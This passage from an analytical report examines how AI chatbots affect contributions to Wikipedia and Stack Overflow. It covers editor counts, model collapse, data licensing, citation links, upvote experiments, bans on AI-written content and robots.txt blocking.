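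Lyu and colleagues chose this method because a 2024 study by Reeves, Yin and Simperl had found no significant drop in Wikipedia's overall activity after ChatGPT's release, and they thought averages might hide losses on the articles ChatGPT could best replace. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used later data and found a slight fall in views of some science categories in the second half of 2024, but could not say whether LLMs had caused it. They also estimated from changes in word frequency that LLMs had influenced about 1% of the text in some categories, so at least some editors were using AI to contribute rather than leaving because of it.

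### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, argues that AI is "an accelerant, not the fire". In this view, younger people had already stopped looking things up in an encyclopedia and were getting fragments of information from social media, and Wikipedia had failed to attract the billions of people who came online in countries such as India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Henner's main evidence is a long fall in new registrations, which Henner compares with a rise in edits. The figures below are monthly averages.

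| | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 (part of year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New registrations | 317,000 | 286,000 | 202,000 |
| Edits | 15.6 million | 21.6 million | 21.4 million |

From 2016 to 2025, registrations fell by 36% and edits rose by 37%. Henner concludes that a shrinking group of volunteers is doing more of the work. But the edit count combines edits by existing and new editors, and the number of registrations doesn't show how many people were editing. The rise in edits had also ended by 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

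The same figures are consistent with a larger role for AI than Henner's slogan suggests. Registrations fell by about 2% a year up to 2021 and about 8% a year after that, so nearly three-quarters of the loss came in the later period. Without figures for the years in between, it's impossible to tell how much of that came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The pandemic also raised registrations in 2020, so part of the later fall may be a return to normal.

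Henner's essay is a personal view, written with help from Anthropic's model Claude, and readers complained that they couldn't trace the data behind its charts. One reader also suspected that the edit counts included Wikidata, a database where software often splits one change into many small edits. If so, the 37% figure overstates the growth in writing. The fall in newcomers has better support. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Investigate Contributor metrics growth in Wikidata (and Commons)* (2025) reports that the number of new active editors fell by 20% between 2019 and 2024, with the decline starting in 2021.

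The number of newcomers then rose slightly in May, June and July 2025 compared with a year earlier, as the Foundation was discovering that human readership had fallen. The increase may have come from Wikidata and the image library Wikimedia Commons rather than Wikipedia, since both were gaining contributors later that year.

The number of Wikipedia editors fell most sharply long before chatbots. The number of people making at least five edits a month peaked at 54,510 in March 2007 and then fell to about 40,000, according to ITPro's *Wikipedia says editor numbers are 'stable'*. It was down to 31,000 by the summer of 2013, according to Robertson's *Why are editors leaving the world's biggest encyclopedia?* (2013). Critics blamed the decline on growing bureaucracy and a poor welcome for new editors.

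Recent counts don't show another fall of that kind, but they are hard to compare. The Foundation's 273,000 is an average for the year to June 2025 across all the Wikipedias. Seets and colleagues report more than 600,000 users with at least one edit in the past 30 days, as of December 2025. The gap is too large to be growth in a few months, but the higher figure may include the same person once for each language they edit in.

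The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reported in June that English Wikipedia had reached a milestone number of highly active editors, which suggests that this group was growing. None of these counts extends to autumn 2026. So far, there is no clear sign that the total number of active editors has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, though fewer new editors were joining until at least 2024.

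A shortage of newcomers could take years to affect that total, because long-standing editors can keep working. According to the Foundation's plan, there is already a shortage of new administrators and other new editors with special powers.

Readership may also depend on editing. Villa found that the most recently edited tenth of English articles lost about 7% of their views, compared with 34% for the tenth that had gone longest without an edit. This may be because editors prefer popular subjects, and Japanese Wikipedia showed almost no such difference. But if recently edited articles do keep their readers better, losing editors would reduce Wikipedia's readership further, beyond the decline caused by AI.

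## Whether the loss matters, and what could keep people contributing

If people contribute less to open knowledge sites, AI models could get worse because they have less new human writing to learn from, and the public could lose knowledge that people now work out in private. There is little sign so far of harm to the models, though that danger gets a lot of attention. The loss to the public is easier to establish.

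### Do future models need the commons?

Stack Overflow and its sister sites contribute about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia, by weight, to The Pile, a widely used training collection, according to *Good Question!*. In 2024, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argued that ChatGPT was therefore cutting off its own supply of training text. Researchers already feared that developers would run out of human text, and early experiments suggested that text written by models was a poor replacement.

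In the best-known of those experiments, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained models repeatedly on their own output. A model tends to reproduce common material too often and rare material too seldom, so the rare material becomes scarcer with each round until it disappears, an effect researchers call model collapse.

Developers can instead keep the human text they already have and add only machine-written text that passes some check. More recent papers make narrower claims. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, warn of collapse where machine-written text enters scraped training data without controls. Kallel and El Louadi treat model collapse as only an analogy for the loss of human knowledge, because collapse is a statistical effect of training, while people's contributions depend on incentives and institutions.

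Monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell by 99% between November 2022 and September 2026. Over the same period, AI models went from writing short pieces of code to completing whole software tasks. If their progress had depended on a steady supply of new Stack Overflow threads, programming should have been among the first abilities to suffer.

Part of the reason is that a computer can check code. AI developers can have a model attempt the same problem many times, then train it on the attempts that pass tests. They can also train on public code, official documentation and their own users' chats. Much of what Wikipedia covers can't be checked this way, such as claims about a medieval treaty or a newly elected mayor. Progress in programming is therefore weak evidence that models could do without new Wikipedia articles.

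Four years may also be too short a test. If a tenth of the knowledge in a commons goes out of date each year, about 66% of it would still be current after four years without new contributions. The prediction that AI's answers will get worse where people rely on them most has so far not held for programming, but that may be because models can still draw on older contributions.

General progress in models could also hide problems with new tools and rare topics. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT might be little help with a new programming language because its training data contained few examples. People would then have less reason to adopt the language, leaving fewer examples to train the next model. This argument is weaker now that many models can look up documentation while they work. But documentation describes how a tool should behave, while Stack Overflow threads often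 recorded what went wrong, such as an update that broke another program.

A fair test would compare how well models fix undocumented faults in tools released before and after 2023 that have similar documentation and amounts of public code. If models did much worse on the newer tools, the lack of Stack Overflow threads about those tools would be a likely reason.

### What the public loses

*Good Question!* points out that declining participation makes these sites less valuable to people, regardless of what language models turn out to need. A question asked in a private chat leaves no public record, but how much that matters depends on the chatbot's answer.

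When a chatbot answers a question correctly, the public loses little by not having a record of it, because the next person can ask and get much the same answer. The loss is larger when the chatbot is wrong. On Stack Overflow, someone could post a correction and every later visitor would see it. A programmer who works out why a chatbot's answer fails has no reason to publish the fix, so the next person may get the same wrong answer.

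When a chat fails, the AI company can learn from it, but its competitors can't. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could entrench the leading company. More users give it more chats, which improve its model and attract still more users, while the open data that a rival could train on stops growing. No single company controls the market so far, and several offer models of similar ability. But those companies all have large private records. A university or a new company doesn't, and it has less new public text to use instead.

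Contributors also lose out, because employers treat a good Stack Overflow record as a sign of skill and private chats don't add to it. For Wikipedia, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research that readers in developing countries read articles in more detail and more often read to learn for its own sake. These readers would probably suffer most if articles went out of date.

### Payment

Payments have brought the sites money, but there is no evidence that they have increased contributions. The best evidence is for encouragement, which has been tested in experiments. There is weaker evidence that links increase contributions on discussion sites, and that bans on AI-written text do so outside technical subjects.

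The Wikimedia Foundation sells companies faster and more reliable access to its data through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, though the articles themselves stay free. The service has become profitable. It took in $8.3 million in the 2024–25 financial year, up from $3.4 million the year before, and had 13 commercial customers, though some were on trial or paid in kind. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller companies.

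The income from Enterprise helps cover the cost of serving crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. Crawlers account for 65% of the Foundation's most expensive traffic, according to Noroozian and colleagues, and bandwidth for downloads of images and other media has grown by 50% since January 2024. But Enterprise's $8.3 million was only 4% of the Foundation's revenue, and most of the rest comes from donors, many of whom respond to banners on the site. If that other revenue fell by 8%, in line with the fall in readers, the Foundation would lose about $16 million, nearly twice what Enterprise brought in.

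Stack Overflow also licenses its data. In May 2024 it announced an agreement with OpenAI to bring more of its content into ChatGPT. The number of questions on the site kept falling afterwards, and fell faster in 2025 than in 2024. It might have fallen further without the deal, but there is no visible sign that the deal helped. Scholtz and colleagues describe how the company's AI initiatives have divided the community, so the deal may also have lost the company some goodwill.

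The main objection is that the host gets the money for work the volunteers do. Paying the volunteers directly could backfire. *Good Question!* cites research in which cash rewards tended to weaken people's other reasons for contributing. It would also be hard to decide whom to pay, because no single person or organisation owns a commons. Henner wants Wikimedia to sell more services, such as fact-checking for AI companies, and to spend more on recruitment and editing tools. That could bring in contributors, but nobody has measured whether it does.

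### Credit and links

AI companies could instead name their sources and link to them, so that readers can still find them. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of this on Reddit in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. Google's ordinary results include Reddit's adult communities, but its AI Overviews are not allowed to cite them. They compared 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025, before and after Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024.

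Relative to the adult communities, the general ones each gained 12.6 comments a day, or 12.0%, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. Answers on Reddit are comments, so this is some evidence that people gave more answers. The researchers found no clear change in new posts, which include the questions.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Average daily comments rose from 105.4 to 114.5 in the general communities and fell from 32.3 to 28.8 in the adult ones, so about a quarter of the estimated effect comes from the adult communities' decline. If something unrelated to AI Overviews caused that decline, the gain is closer to 9%. The result for comments also loses statistical significance if, without AI Overviews, the two groups would have diverged by more than 30% of their largest divergence before August 2024.

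The gain was more than twice as large in communities built on opinions and experiences as in those built on facts. A summary can give someone the capital of France, but a person wondering what it is like to live in Paris may want to read the whole discussion. In August 2025 Google worldwide launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions on the search page. The researchers estimate that the gain then fell from about 17 extra comments a day to under five in experience-based communities, and from about eight to five in fact-based ones. Zhang and colleagues had only a few months of data after the launch, so the gain may have shrunk further since.

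Links are less effective at sending readers to an encyclopedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that AI Overviews reduced Wikipedia's search referrals by about 5%, even though they cite it very often. Stack Overflow's answers are also mostly factual, so links probably won't bring many of its users back. Chatbots send even fewer people to their sources. Henner quotes Stanford research in which the click-through rate was 0.33% from AI chatbots, compared with 8.6% from Google Search.

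Credit might still motivate people who already contribute. Henner suggests showing Wikipedia's editors how widely AI products use their work, so that they see its effect even when readers never visit the site. Somebody should test this, since it would cost little.

### Encouragement

*Good Question!* reports an experiment on Stack Overflow that ran from June to October 2022. The researchers picked new questions at random and gave them one or two anonymous upvotes, the first within six hours of posting. Each upvote was worth ten reputation points, and the typical participant had only 15. The researchers followed 22,856 people, including a comparison group whose questions got no extra votes.

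| Within four weeks | No extra upvote | Extra upvote | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked another question | 27.1% | 28.8% | 6.3% |
| Answered someone else's question | 16.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% |

A second upvote had no further effect. First-time posters responded to upvotes about as much as experienced users. The effect on asking questions had faded by 12 weeks, but the effect on answering them lasted.

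The upvote worked partly by moving the question up the site's rankings, where more people saw it and someone was more likely to answer. This extra exposure and help had little effect on whether people asked again but a good deal on whether they answered others' questions, perhaps because people who have received help are more willing to give it. More participants dropped out of the comparison group than the group with two upvotes, mostly because they or the site had deleted the question, but the results held even under worst-case assumptions about the missing people.

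*Good Question!* also cites experiments on Wikipedia in which symbolic awards raised editor retention by about 20%, and awards from fellow editors raised productivity by 60%. Together, these findings make encouragement the best-supported way to raise contributions.

But encouragement only reaches people who have already posted, and the Stack Overflow experiment ended before ChatGPT's release. The site had 969 questions in September 2026. If each came from a different person and an extra upvote worked as well as it did in 2022, upvoting all of them would lead about 20 more people to answer a question and 16 more to ask another. The effect on answering might now be smaller, because it depends partly on someone being there to answer. If the site upvoted everything automatically, votes would soon become meaningless.

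### Rules on AI-written text

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT-written answers within a week of the chatbot's release. A ban could help by assuring askers that a person will answer and by sparing regular contributors from checking answers that sound plausible but are wrong. It could also drive away people who rely on AI to write.

*Unraveling the Impact* (Borwankar and colleagues, 2026) compared Stack Overflow with a Reddit programming forum before and after the ban. Answers on Stack Overflow became longer and more complex, and got more upvotes. But users posted fewer questions and answers, and there seem to have been fewer first-time contributors.

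The ban probably didn't cause all of that fall, and may not have caused any of it. It began days after ChatGPT came out, when questions on Stack Overflow were declining and Reddit's programming forums didn't see a similar decline. A comparison with Reddit therefore measures ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow together with the ban's. Evidence from Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and from an experiment with 440 people also supports the results on writing style.

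Ma, He and colleagues (2026) make a better comparison in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*. They matched the 18 Stack Exchange communities that had banned AI-written answers by April 2023 with similar communities that had no ban, so ChatGPT was available to users of both groups. Questions rose by 13% on average after a ban. Answers per question stayed the same, which implies that total answers rose by roughly as much. But the share of questions with an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%.

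Both effects appeared only outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Questions increased where AI was less reliable and where people valued the social side of a site, while answers slowed down where AI was good at the subject. A ban may therefore help a community about parenting or religion, but there is little reason to expect one to revive Stack Overflow. Ma and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wang and Zheng that found fewer questions and answers after bans in a sample dominated by Stack Overflow.

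On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteers prohibited using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use LLMs to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, provided a person reviews the changes, and to translate articles from other languages. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the rule. The previous rule prohibited only using AI to create new articles from scratch, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026).

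Wikipedia's stated reason for banning AI-generated articles is that LLM-written text often violates its core content policies. Reports about such text had also been overwhelming editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The ban is difficult to enforce because some people naturally write like a chatbot. Under the guideline, editors should therefore judge whether the text meets the content policies and not reject an article for its style alone, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

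Nobody has yet shown whether the rule keeps more editors than it turns away. Newcomers are most at risk of being turned away. Kim and colleagues cite an interview study in which experienced editors used AI to branch out into new topics, while newcomers had their AI-assisted edits rejected for breaking guidelines they didn't know.

### Withholding

Sites can also try to keep AI companies out, usually with robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a site's owner doesn't want crawlers to copy. Henner cites a Cloudflare estimate that Anthropic's crawlers fetch nearly 50,000 pages for every visitor the company sends back, which helps explain why a site would block them. But crawlers can ignore the file or hide their identity. Noroozian and colleagues warn that such blocks can also shut out researchers and web archives. If free data became scarce, the companies rich enough to buy data would gain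 an advantage. Noroozian and colleagues want standards that let a site admit search engines and archives but refuse AI training.

Contributors could also withhold their work. Vincent and colleagues call the power this might give them "data leverage". Technology companies depend on what volunteers write, so volunteers acting together could demand better terms. But AI companies already have copies of the archive, and one person's absence makes no difference to them. A boycott would need a very large number of people, most of whom have never met, to give up something they enjoy. Programming models also kept improving while Stack Overflow lost nearly all its new questions, which suggests that its contributors have little leverage left.

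Some people withdraw anyway. A 2024 study by Peukert and colleagues, cited in *Good Question!*, found that contributors to the photography site Unsplash uploaded less and left at higher rates after their pictures went into an AI training dataset. This suggests that training on people's work can itself discourage them, even if the site loses no visitors. Keeping AI companies out might therefore retain some contributors, though nobody has tested that on Wikipedia or Stack Overflow. Withdrawing work as a bargaining tactic deprives the site's other users first, because it doesn't take back pictures that a company has already copied.
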